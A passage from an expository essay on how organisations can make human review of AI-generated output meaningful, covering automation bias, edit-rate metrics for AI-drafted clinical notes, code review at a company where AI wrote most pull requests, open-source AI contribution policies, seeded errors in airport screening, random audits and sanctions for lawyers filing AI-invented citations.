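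Experiments with real pilots suggest that how people understand their responsibility also matters. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tried to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. They may have been more careful to begin with, so this does not show that feeling more accountable would change how other people behave.

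The pilots also tended to remember seeing confirming signals that had not been there. This is a problem for any rule that accepts a reviewer's word as proof, because a doctor might sincerely say they had checked a message against the patient's record when they had not.

Changing what the AI displays sometimes helps. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians diagnosed 63% of cases correctly on their own but only 53% with inaccurate AI advice. When the AI could withhold its answer, they got 62% right, although they missed more conditions that were present. Explanations have been less useful. According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased advice, and another study found that explanations made doctors agree more with the diagnoses they were shown.

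### Edit rates for AI-written notes

Doctors also use AI to write clinical notes. "Ambient" systems listen to a consultation and draft the note, which the doctor edits and signs. Since the health record stores both versions, a hospital can easily calculate how much the doctor changed and may be tempted to treat that as a measure of quality.

*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* says that text-similarity measures usually give each note a single score without showing what changed. The "words adjusted" figure that Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues report for patient messages shows even less, because it is only the difference in length between the draft and the final reply. A clinician who replaced every word of a 50-word draft with 50 others would score zero.

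In one example, the draft advised a patient to wait three weeks after a norovirus infection before sending in a stool sample. The clinician changed this to four weeks and added sympathy and a friendly ending. Changing the waiting time would add little to the score, as with the missing "not" in the translation example.

Aiming for fewer edits is a sensible way to save time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a tool that compares AI replies with replies written with the help of health professionals. Its developers used the tool in a study of 146,000 patient conversations. They also created a system to make drafts sound more like the doctors who would send them, according to Today's Hospitalist's *Writing patient messages with AI*. Timothy Burdick, one of the researchers, said that a doctor who has to edit 75% of a message may spend longer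 on it than writing one from scratch.

But doctors will probably make fewer edits to a draft in their own style, whether or not its medical advice is right. As with GPT-5's idiomatic translations, good style could give them one less reason to read closely. A hospital could be misled if it treated a falling edit rate as evidence of accuracy or demanded more edits as evidence of care.

Careful review can greatly reduce errors in notes. *For the Record*, a review of this technology in dentistry and wider health care, cites research in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words often make no sense in context, which may have helped the reviewers. According to the paper, omissions may be particularly hard to identify because the clinician has to notice that something is missing. If a patient mentions an allergy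 and the AI leaves it out, the note can still make sense.

In simulations covered by the same review, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. At that rate, a clinician who sees 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing notes. Any target for the number of edits would therefore take a lot of clinicians' time, which is especially hard to justify if some of the edits only change the style.

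### Whether heavier editors catch more errors

To answer this question, a study could measure how much each doctor changes the sound drafts and see whether those who change more also correct more of the faulty ones. Biro's set of 14 sound drafts and four faulty ones would suit this, although 20 doctors and four errors are too few for a precise answer. Comparing edited drafts with unedited ones cannot answer the question, because every correction is an edit, so the edited drafts will contain more corrections even if most editing is cosmetic.

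Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, recorded whether doctors' changes were right, but the doctors were revising their own answers rather than an AI draft. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. After answering each question, they saw an AI system's answer with citations to medical literature, judged whether the citations supported it, and could then revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

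Doctors switched to the AI's answer 64% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right, and gave up a correct answer 35% of the time when the AI was wrong. Treating these as a hit rate and a false-alarm rate gives a d′ of about 0.7, so the doctors could tell good advice from bad, but not very well. The next table divides the cases by what the doctors thought of the citations.

| Doctor's judgement | Switched to the AI's right answer | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong | d′ |
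|---|---|---|---|
| At least one citation supports the AI | 77% | 65% | 0.3 |
| No citation supports the AI | 34% | 8% | 1.0 |

Citations that seemed to support the AI's answer made doctors much more willing to follow it, but no better at telling when they should. The AI had chosen the evidence the doctors looked at. The figures for wrong AI answers come from only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not assign the citations at random, so wrong answers with convincing citations may have belonged to harder questions.

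Doctors who edit an AI-drafted message are moving away from what the AI wrote, but these doctors gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, so those who revised it were usually moving towards the AI. If a hospital used this order and gave doctors credit for revisions, it would be rewarding them for agreeing with the AI.

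## Code review: what reviewers change and what they miss

In most software projects, code goes into the product only after someone other than its author has reviewed it. Reviewers usually write comments and leave the changes to the author, whereas doctors edit drafted messages themselves. A rule that rewards changes would therefore credit reviewers who leave many comments or ask for many revisions, but not those who check sound code and approve it.

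### From a proposed change to merged code

*Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (Bacchelli and Bird, 2013) describes the process at Microsoft, where more than 40,000 developers had used a review tool called CodeFlow. A developer submits the altered files with a description and a list of reviewers. The tool emails the reviewers and shows them each file with the differences highlighted. They comment on particular lines, the developer replies or revises the code, and the reviewers look again. Once satisfied, they sign off, and the developer can merge the change into the shared version of the program. On GitHub, a website that hosts many open-source projects, a proposed change is called a pull request.

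Managers can measure the number of comments, rounds of revision and approvals, and the time from first review to merge. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) calculated all of these in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* for a software company whose own target was merged pull requests per engineer per month. Rewarding approvals or fast turnaround would favour reviewers who approve code without reading it, while rewarding comments would favour those who object to variable names.

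Automated accounts produced about 38% of the review records at the company that He and colleagues studied, and review bots wrote about half of all comments. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) warns that bot activity can make review effort look greater than it is unless bot and human activity are separated.

Even a useful human comment does not prove that anyone fixed an error. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) points out that the author may fix the problem only partly, or that someone may later undo a successful fix.

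### What reviewers comment on

Most of what code reviewers raise is about how easy the code is to read and change, rather than bugs. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) examined 388 defects found in nine industrial reviews and 371 found in 23 student reviews. About 75% of the defects had no effect on what the program visibly did. Mäntylä and Lassenius call these evolvability defects because they make the program harder to develop further, as repeated code and overlong sections do. They counted as a defect anything that the review team agreed fell short on quality, and a stricter definition would have produced a smaller share of evolvability defects.

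Beller and colleagues (2014), in *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects*, found the same 75:25 ratio of maintainability changes to functional changes among more than 1,400 changes that developers made to reviewed code in two projects. Developers at Microsoft named finding defects as their main reason for reviewing, but when Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments, defects ranked only fourth among the topics, according to the blog post *the unexpected outcomes of code review* (2013). Improvements such as better readability and consistency ranked first. The comments about defects mostly concerned small logic errors. Finding deeper ones requires the reviewer to understand the code, which Bacchelli and Bird identify as the main difficulty.

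A change that only makes code easier to read can save work later, even though it looks cosmetic and the program behaves as before. Programmers often have to change code again, and untidy code slows them down. Mäntylä and Lassenius cite an experiment with two systems that did the same thing, one better structured than the other. Adding features to the worse one took 28% longer, and fixing errors took 36% longer. At that rate, if a tidy module would need 100 hours of later feature work, the untidy version would need 128. Spending two hours reorganising it would save 26 hours overall, but those two hours would be wasted if nobody touched the module again. Microsoft's Office division set aside 20% of its development effort for such work.

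The 75% share therefore does not show that reviewers spend most of their time on trivia. Some evidence suggests, though, that they comment on the wrong things. *Exploring the Potential of Large Language Models in Fine-Grained Review Comment Classification* (2025) describes a survey in which developers rated comments about functional defects, logic and the overall approach as most useful, and comments about documentation, organisation and layout as less useful. It also cites research showing that reviewers of defective files often discussed maintainability instead of function. The minor issues may have distracted them from the bugs, or messy files may both attract more comments about maintainability and contain more bugs.

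Software could do some of this work. *What are code reviews really good for?* discusses a study of seven open-source projects, which found that tools could accurately detect 38% of the classified defects. AI reviewers also seem to focus on different problems than people do. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026), 75.9% of comments by the AI reviewer CodeRabbit concerned function, although developers rejected about 56% of its comments.

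### A company that doubled its output

A study by He and colleagues gives the most detailed account of what happens to human review when AI writes most of the code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

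The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its own. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Humans approved about half of pull requests without commenting. The share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The table converts these shares into approximate numbers, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025.

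| Human review | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approval without comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, even though the share with comments nearly halved. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment. This suggests that reviewers had little time for more detailed review, so most of the extra pull requests were approved without comment. This fits Naito's argument that review becomes nominal when the workload exceeds reviewers' capacity.

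The median pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61. The blog Entropic Thoughts cites a 2010 software engineering book which says that reviewers find about one defect every ten minutes if they read fewer than about 50 lines in that time. At 50 lines per ten minutes, the median pull request would take seven minutes to read in early 2025 and 12 minutes in April 2026. With twice as many to review, a reviewer would have needed about three and a half times as long to read them all.

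Some of the silent approvals may have followed a careful check. After allowing for size, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than others by the same author in the same month, and they received about 9% more human comments. This is some evidence that reviewers did not simply approve them without checking, though the pull requests may have spent much of the extra time waiting in a queue.

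The company's crude measures of quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow merged AI-authored code with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and maintainability problems. The automated reviewers may have caught the bugs that people no longer looked for. If most human comments concern maintainability, losing them would gradually make the code harder to work on, and that effect would take longer to appear.

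The multitask model from the opening section would predict some of this, because the company measured merged pull requests but not the depth of review, and reviews became less thorough. However, the larger volume could have had the same effect without any target, and the company introduced automated review at about the same time. With only one company to study, the researchers could not separate these causes.

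### AI agents in open-source projects

In open-source projects, anyone can propose a change, called a pull request, and maintainers, who are often volunteers, decide whether to merge it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and only 16% showed any human participation.

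These figures exaggerate how differently people treat AI code. In projects with pull requests from both people and agents, humans visibly took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. Duma and colleagues also warn that a maintainer may inspect code without leaving a comment, but they had to count silent approvals as no review because nothing in the record showed whether anyone had looked.

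About 26% of human comments on the agents' pull requests were instructions to AI agents, such as telling one to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on people's pull requests. A reviewer may need to examine the code closely before giving such an instruction, or may just pass on an error message. The researchers first tried to separate real evaluation from routine remarks such as "LGTM" ("looks good to me"), but merged the two categories because their annotators disagreed too often. A manager who wanted to reward only substantive comments would have the same difficulty telling them apart from routine ones.

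*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no such difference at their company. More rounds could mean that the code was worse or that the reviewers were stricter.

A larger volume of contributions may also hurt newcomers. Rahman and colleagues describe research on 294 projects which estimated that AI-generated contributions reduced the merge rate for one-time contributors' pull requests by 18%. Maintainers with too much to read may give up on newcomers sooner, though newcomers may also be submitting worse code.

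AI code can be harder to check even when it works. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) show in *Position* that agents' solutions to a standard set of programming problems were consistently longer than the reference solutions. They add that when the same AI writes both the code and the tests, the tests are not independent evidence, because the AI may misunderstand the task in the same way in both. The reviewer then has to check the tests as well.

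These studies measure how much people wrote and how long code took to merge. Biro's study planted errors in messages to patients and counted how many the reviewers found, but none of these studies did the same with bugs in AI-written code. They therefore cannot show whether people are worse at reviewing AI code or whether heavy commenters catch more bugs.

### Why a quick approval can be rational

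A reviewer spends time on checking now, while a missed bug may cause trouble months later, perhaps for another team. Lijo's search formula, in which q is the chance of an error and k the mean number of minutes it takes to find one, shows when this makes checking a poor bargain for the reviewer. If an escaped bug would eventually cost the reviewer c minutes, and we ignore the time needed for repairs, the first minute of checking saves the reviewer more than a minute only when

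c > k/q

Suppose one change in 20 contains a serious bug that takes an average of ten minutes to find. Checking saves the reviewer time only if an escaped bug would take up more than 200 minutes of their own time. If it would take up 40 hours of the company's time but only two of the reviewer's, the company would want about 25 minutes of checking, while the reviewer would save time by not checking at all. A reviewer who expected to spend ten hours dealing with the bug would check for about 11 minutes.

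If an automated reviewer caught half the bugs first, the human reviewer's threshold would double to 400 minutes. The company should also want less human checking, about 18 minutes instead of 25. Some of the decline in human comments at He's company may have been a sensible response to automated review, if the automated reviewers were good.

The argument omits other reasons to review carefully. Maintainers may have to work with the code for years, which raises c. Bacchelli and Bird also found that people review to share knowledge and keep up with their colleagues' work, so reviewers can benefit from reading bug-free code.

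The figures reported by He and colleagues fit this explanation, but they also fit the possibility that reviewers wanted to check more and had no time. A company could distinguish the two by making some reviewers responsible for fixing any bugs they approved, without changing their workload. If those reviewers then checked more closely, lack of time was not the whole explanation.

### What projects require of people who submit AI code

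Open-source projects have quickly written rules for AI contributions. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) analysed 281 policies, mostly from the 2,000 most popular projects on GitHub. About 83% permitted or encouraged AI-written code and 15% banned it. Two-thirds required a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing, testing and understanding the code, and 43% made the contributor accountable for it.

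The rules differ in how they treat a contributor who checks AI code carefully and finds nothing to change. Many projects combine several of the requirements in this table.

| Requirement | Examples | Checked but unchanged AI code |
|---|---|---|
| Human authorship | NLnet Labs, Zig | Banned |
| Visible human input | Apache Flink, mypy | Allowed, but maintainers may reject it if it looks unrefined |
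| Human review | LLVM, Selenium | Allowed |
| A person who answers for the code | Linux kernel, Mastodon | Allowed |

Bans on AI code do not reward contributors for editing it. The text editor project CodeMirror refuses code that AI has written "either partially or fully", so a contributor who reworked half of the AI's code would still break the rule. Under copyright law, however, that contributor could own the reworked parts.

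Rules about visible human input come closer to rewarding edits. Apache Flink, a data-processing project, closes pull requests that "look AI-generated without author refinement". Its examples include unreviewed prose and tests that do not exercise the change, so the rule mainly targets poor work. Mypy, a tool for checking Python programs, closes new contributors' pull requests if they are mostly AI-generated "with little human input". A newcomer who had spent a day testing AI code without changing it might reasonably worry that the testing would not count as input.

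The terminal program Ghostty requires AI-generated content in issues and discussions to be "reviewed and edited by a human" (quoted in Hora and Robbes, 2026, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*). The project explains that AI writes too much and people should trim it. Ghostty doesn't require contributors to edit AI-generated code, but they must understand everything they submit and be able to explain it without AI.

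LLVM, a project that builds compilers (programs that translate code into computer instructions), gives clear credit for review. Contributors must read and review everything AI writes for them before asking anyone else to look at it. One of LLVM's examples of an acceptable contribution is AI-generated documentation that a person "reviewed for correctness", with no mention of edits. PicoClaw, an AI assistant project, accepts both AI-written code that the contributor "reviewed and validated" and AI drafts with significant human modifications, and it puts them in separate categories.

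LLVM adopted its rule because AI-assisted nuisance contributions increased during 2025, according to *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions*. The policy calls a contribution "extractive" if reviewing it takes more effort than the contribution is worth to the project. Someone who submits unread AI output saves time by leaving a maintainer to check it. Requiring the contributor to review it first moves some of that work back to them.

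The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* bars AI systems from adding the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies a contribution. A human must review all the AI-generated code, add their own name and take full responsibility. Some companies have similar rules for their open-source projects. Oracle's Graal project holds the person who submits a change responsible for all of it, including the AI-assisted part. Astral, which makes Python tools, tells contributors that they are responsible for the code they publish and that Astral is responsible for what it merges.

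Making someone answer for the code should encourage checking by raising c in the formula, provided they expect consequences. A signature alone may have little effect. In the cockpit experiments, attempts to make pilots feel more accountable made no significant difference. It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) reports that Sasha Levin, the developer who promised to write the kernel's policy, did not commit to enforcing it.

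### How maintainers judge whether someone checked the code

Maintainers cannot watch contributors review their code, so they rely on visible clues. Rahman and colleagues' list of these clues includes test results, a clear description, replies to questions and "signs of manual adaptation". The last clue works like informal edit credit. Code that a person has visibly reworked may look more trustworthy than equally good code that the person tested and left alone. A contributor could exploit this by renaming a few variables or asking the AI to make the code look less uniform.

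The 239 practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' survey were more willing to spend time on a pull request if it had a limited scope, a reason that fitted the project, evidence beyond the automatic checks and someone to maintain the code later. They did not reject pull requests just because AI had written them. A contributor can meet all four conditions without editing the AI's code.

Programmers also have better ways to show that they checked code than most of the people in the earlier cases. LLVM cites a pull request that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that can verify that compiler optimizations do not change what a program does. Anyone can rerun such a proof, whoever wrote the code. For ordinary changes, a contributor can describe a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The test is weaker evidence if AI also wrote it, but a maintainer can at least read and run it.

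Asking contributors about their code also helps, since those who have not read it will struggle to explain it. They could have an AI system answer for them, which may be one reason 28% of the policies that Hora and colleagues studied ban AI-written communication. Rahman and colleagues cite research that associates explicit AI policies with more disclosure and richer discussion during review. Projects that write such policies may have been more careful to begin with, so this does not show that the policies caused the difference.

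A mistaken judgement can harm an honest contributor. Hora and colleagues found 188 countermeasures against low-quality AI contributions in the policies they studied. Almost half involved closing pull requests with little or no review, and a fifth involved banning or blocking people.

### Whether counting produces trivial work

The best test of whether counting pull requests leads programmers to produce trivial changes comes from He and colleagues, and it suggests that the company's target did not have this effect. Splitting work to meet the target would have made pull requests smaller, but their median size nearly doubled, and the share with ten or fewer changed lines fell from 31% to 22%. New features and bug fixes grew faster than the total number of pull requests, while routine maintenance grew at about the same rate.

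This is encouraging, but AI had made it much easier to meet the target honestly. Pull requests may also be longer partly because AI writes wordier code. The target applied to people who wrote code, so the result does not show how reviewers would respond if their employer counted comments. Adding a comment about a variable name takes far less work than producing another pull request.

No study appears to have tested directly whether a counting rule leads reviewers to make trivial comments. Researchers recognise such comments as a bad habit in code review, and programmers complain about nitpicking, but neither shows that a counting rule is to blame. Complaints about AI code are better documented. Rahman and colleagues describe an analysis of 1,154 Reddit and Hacker News posts about low-quality AI content, in which the burden of review was one of three main themes. Those posts show what bothers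 some programmers, but not how common the problem is or what causes it.

A company could test whether counting comments encourages nitpicking by showing comment counts to the managers of some teams, chosen at random. If it does, reviewers on those teams should write more comments about naming and layout than reviewers on other teams, without prompting any more fixes to how the program works. The company would also need to know how many bugs each group missed, because reviewers who comment more might be reading more closely.

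## Proposals that reward finding errors

An employer can reward reviewers for catching errors only if someone knows where the errors are. Sales planners find out when the sales figures come in, but most people who review AI output never find out. To address this, an employer can plant errors, have a second person recheck some of the finished work, or wait for errors to surface and punish whoever let them through. It can also ask reviewers for their own answer before they see the AI's, so that agreeing with the AI is evidence that they did the work.

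### False bombs in real luggage

Airports have long used planted, or seeded, errors to test their security officers. Officers who screen luggage X-rays almost never see a real bomb, and they are worse at spotting things that rarely appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, which *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail. The system inserts a prerecorded image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray images of 1–4% of bags. Officers press a button when they suspect a threat and immediately learn whether it was a projection. If it was, they look at the bag again without the projected image; otherwise, a colleague searches the bag.

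Such tests can give the same two rates that Peh and colleagues use to score checking:

catch rate = projected threats reported / projected threats shown

false-alarm rate = harmless test images reported / harmless test images shown

An officer who reports 170 of 200 projected threats and 10 of 200 harmless test images has a catch rate of 85% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Reporting every bag would raise both rates to 100%.

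Many airports know only the first rate, how often officers detect threats. The usual system projects images of threats into X-ray images of passengers' bags. An officer who rejects a bag with no projection may have found a real forbidden item, such as a large bottle of water, so the rejection can't simply be counted as a false alarm. Measuring false alarms properly requires images of whole bags already confirmed to be harmless. Buser and colleagues had four years of data from a European airport, covering 728 officers and about 1.2 million projections, but no usable figures on false alarms.

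They compared officers' catch rates on planted threats with the results of nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which auditors tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers found the item in 79% of these tests. Officers whose catch rate was one standard deviation higher had nearly 50% higher odds of finding it, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. This is good evidence that planted threats measure a real skill. It doesn't show that planting them improves the skill, because every officer worked with the system.

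A fair score needs many planted threats. An officer who catches 16 out of 20 scores 80%, but their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 92%. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the differences between officers' scores that reflects real differences in performance. About 100 planted threats per officer gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions about individuals, such as sending someone for retraining, require a reliability of at least 0.8, and reaching that took between 159 and 324 planted threats. The number needed rose over the four years as the average catch rate passed 90%, because officers' scores became too similar to tell apart.

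If 3% of AI drafts contain a planted error, a person who reviews 20 drafts a day would need about eight months to see 100 planted errors. An employer could plant more, but every planted error takes up reviewers' time.

### How people game planted errors

*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) warns that officers might learn to search for flaws in the projected images instead of for weapons. In the study, 51 officers rated 600 projected images and judged that 34% showed either a visible flaw, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe, or a scenario no terrorist would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it used a bag.

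The feedback can also mislead officers. Buser and colleagues cite a warning that officers may wrongly assume a bag is safe when the system reports that there was no projection. The airport had to replace only about a tenth of the images each year, so officers saw some of them repeatedly, and part of the rise in catch rates may have come from familiarity.

Some airports reward or penalise officers according to their catch rates, which makes all of this more tempting and may also damage relations with staff. In *Airport security contradictions*, an ethnographic study of checkpoint work, Bassetti (2018) found that a change to threat image projection had unintended effects that could escalate workers' resistance.

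### Planting errors in AI drafts

The method would transfer fairly easily to drafts. A company could change one figure in some of its AI-written reports before review and record the correct one. Reviewers would earn credit for restoring the correct figure but not for swapping synonyms, and those who left sound reports alone would keep a low false-alarm rate.

Planted errors also help estimate how many of the AI's own errors reviewers missed. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 80%. If they also find 20 of the AI's own errors, there were probably about 25 in total, and they missed about five. But this assumes that planted errors are as hard to find as the AI's own. If reviewers catch only 60% of the AI's own errors, there were about 33 in total, and they missed about 13.

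Planted errors are often easier to catch than real ones. The airport's officers did better on projections than in the covert tests. In an experiment by Lijo, an AI system reviewed drafts with planted mistakes. It caught 89% of the wrong figures that belonged to another company and so appeared twice in the draft, but 44–67% of the other kinds. A company that planted mostly duplicates would get a misleadingly high catch rate. It would do better to plant copies of its AI system's actual errors.

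Seeding also eases the problem that Yin and colleagues identified, that paying for accuracy becomes more expensive as the AI improves. If the AI is wrong in 0.5% of drafts and the employer plants an error in another 3%, reviewers have seven times as many chances to show that they are checking. The employer can keep planting errors at the same rate however good the AI becomes.

The pay scheme has to charge for false alarms. Suppose a reviewer earns a bonus b for each error corrected and loses f for each correct statement spoiled. It then pays to change a statement when the chance that it is wrong exceeds

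f / (b + f)

With a bonus of €4 and a charge of €1, the threshold is 20%. With no charge, the threshold is zero, so the reviewer gains by changing anything even slightly doubtful. An employer can choose the two amounts to set a lower threshold for drug doses than for the history section of a company brochure.

A planted error could reach a patient or customer. The airport system removes the false bomb as soon as the officer responds, and software could likewise restore the correct figure after the reviewer signs off. A hospital might still prefer to plant errors only in fictional messages, as Biro and colleagues did, though doctors who recognise the messages as fictional may check them less carefully.

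### Checking a random sample again

Lijo recommends blind audits, which don't require planting errors. In a blind audit, someone checks a finished document against the evidence without knowing how it was produced. The sample has to include drafts that reviewers approved without changes, or a reviewer who changes nothing will never be audited.

Hiding the first reviewer's verdict from the auditor may work better than asking the auditor to ignore it. Lijo cites one study in which AI judges were still influenced by an earlier score after being warned to disregard it. In another, on AI code review, removing misleading background information restored the reviewers' ability to detect errors, but warning them about it did not. Both studies concern AI reviewers, but hiding the verdict from human auditors also takes almost no effort.

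Sample size matters a great deal. In this invented example, two people each review 1,000 drafts, 2% of which contain an error, and the auditor notices 90% of the errors in the rechecked drafts.

| Reviewer | Errors left | Chance that rechecking 50 drafts finds one | Chance that rechecking 200 drafts finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90% of errors | 2 | 9% | 30% |
| Checks nothing | 20 | 59% | 97% |

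If an employer rechecked 50 drafts, a reviewer who does nothing would have about a two in five chance of going undetected. Rechecking 200 would almost always expose that reviewer, but would also find an error in the work of nearly a third of careful reviewers, who would be punished if a single missed error were enough. Counting the errors is fairer, because in the larger sample the idle reviewer would average between three and four and a careful one would usually have none.

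Random rechecking can also show that review has stopped being worthwhile. In Lijo's experiment, the AI that wrote the drafts made no mistakes of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. At the costs Lijo set, a full check was worthwhile only if more than 4.5% of drafts were wrong. One AI reviewer nevertheless checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing. When a cheaper model wrote the draft and a stronger one reviewed it, the work cost 2.2 times as much and took 3.2 times as long as when the stronger model did the whole job.

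The auditors may become careless too, particularly if they rarely find anything. Planting errors in their sample would test them. Reviewers who can predict which drafts the auditors will choose can check only those carefully, so a company should draw the sample after the reviewers have signed off.

### Lawyers who cite invented cases

Courts penalize lawyers for AI errors they fail to catch, which amounts to a large, uncontrolled trial of such penalties. AI systems sometimes invent court cases or quotations, and some lawyers file them without checking. Lawyers get no credit for editing AI text. Under the rules of Delaware's Court of Chancery, for example, anyone who signs a brief certifies that, as far as they know after a reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments rest on existing law.

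The best-known record of hallucinations in legal filings is the database kept by Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). The quarterly count for 2026 has fallen.

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 |

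The third-quarter count was 19% below the first. The fourth quarter was on course for about 200 decisions, though late additions may raise that figure. Charlotin counts only court decisions that deal with invented material, so the number also depends on how often opponents and judges notice an invented citation and decide to write about it.

Penalties may have contributed to the fall, but Charlotin mostly credits better AI models and tools. The evidence for that explanation is mixed. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. The early GPT-4o models invented far fewer citations than the GPT-3.5 models, but GPT-5.1 did worse than those GPT-4o models, inventing 6.57% of its citations. GPT-5.1 was old by the summer of 2026, so the test doesn't show whether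 newer models caused the fall.

The British figures have not fallen. The barrister Matthew Lee's collection had 76 entries on 3 September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, Lee, 2026) and 100 by 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee, 2026). He includes suspected and disputed cases, and the rise may partly reflect more searching. Only 18% of his entries involve lawyers or their firms, while 64% involve people representing themselves, who have no professional licence to lose and may never have heard of the penalties.

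The errors are also changing. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the US appeals court for the Fifth Circuit said in February that they are now often false quotations or statements of law. A single search can show that a case does not exist, but a lawyer has to read a real case to find that it does not support the argument. Lawyers who check only that each case exists will avoid the most embarrassing mistakes but miss these. Some of the fall in the count could therefore be a shift to errors that are harder to notice.

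### What the penalties reward

Penalties vary widely. According to Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026), an Ontario lawyer had to pay the profession's regulator $31,150 in costs, which an expert called the highest figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. In August, Choe-Groves (2026), a judge in Delaware's federal court, declined to punish a lawyer who had filed AI-drafted errors without proper review. She considered how seriously he took the matter and warned that further mistakes might lead to sanctions.

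A penalty makes checking worthwhile if the expected loss from skipping the check exceeds the cost of checking. Suppose that checking every citation in a brief costs $800 of a lawyer's time, that one unchecked brief in 20 contains an invented case, and that somebody notices four out of five of these. A lawyer who skips the check is then caught 4% of the time, so checking saves money on average only if being caught costs more than $20,000, including lost clients and damage to the lawyer's reputation.

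Penalties can also lead people to hide an error instead of correcting it. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), a Delaware dispute over legal fees, one side filed a brief that a lawyer had revised with AI. The day after the opponents pointed out fictitious citations and made-up quotations, the lawyer filed a corrected version. According to the judge, Lori Will, he had "merely deleted quotation marks while preserving the fabricated legal synthesis". The new brief still cited one case for a principle about people who manage others' interests, although that case was about spending company money for personal benefit. Anyone comparing the two versions would see corrections, but the second still misstated the law, and without the quotation marks the errors were harder to spot.

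The lawyer insisted at the time that the cases supported his arguments, so he may have believed the correction was enough. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that he eventually had to pay $2,500 himself. The judge spared his firm, which required an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees in the ethics of using AI. The firm therefore got credit for its review policy even though the review had failed in this case. Giving such credit makes some sense, because a firm that expects to be punished regardless has less reason to train its employees. But an employer could also adopt a policy mainly to protect itself.

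Brinsa also describes a US government lawyer who told a court that his fabricated quotations came from a draft filed by mistake, without mentioning that he had used AI. Masnick's *ai hallucinations* describes lawyers who cited invented cases and then filed a corrected brief that contained more of them. These stories don't show how common such behaviour is, but they do show that a correction needs as much checking as the original.

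In a lawsuit, unlike in most workplaces, an opponent has a strong reason to look for mistakes. A federal judge in New York also ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his false AI citations, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. The payment did not depend on whether they had edited anything. A hospital or newspaper could imitate this by paying a bounty to anyone who finds a mistake in a published text, but it would have to prevent staff from leaving mistakes in for a friend to find.

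### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), the best-known experiment on cognitive forcing, 199 people chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals. A simulated AI suggested swaps, some of them wrong. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with a simple explanation. Others had to give their own answer first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it.

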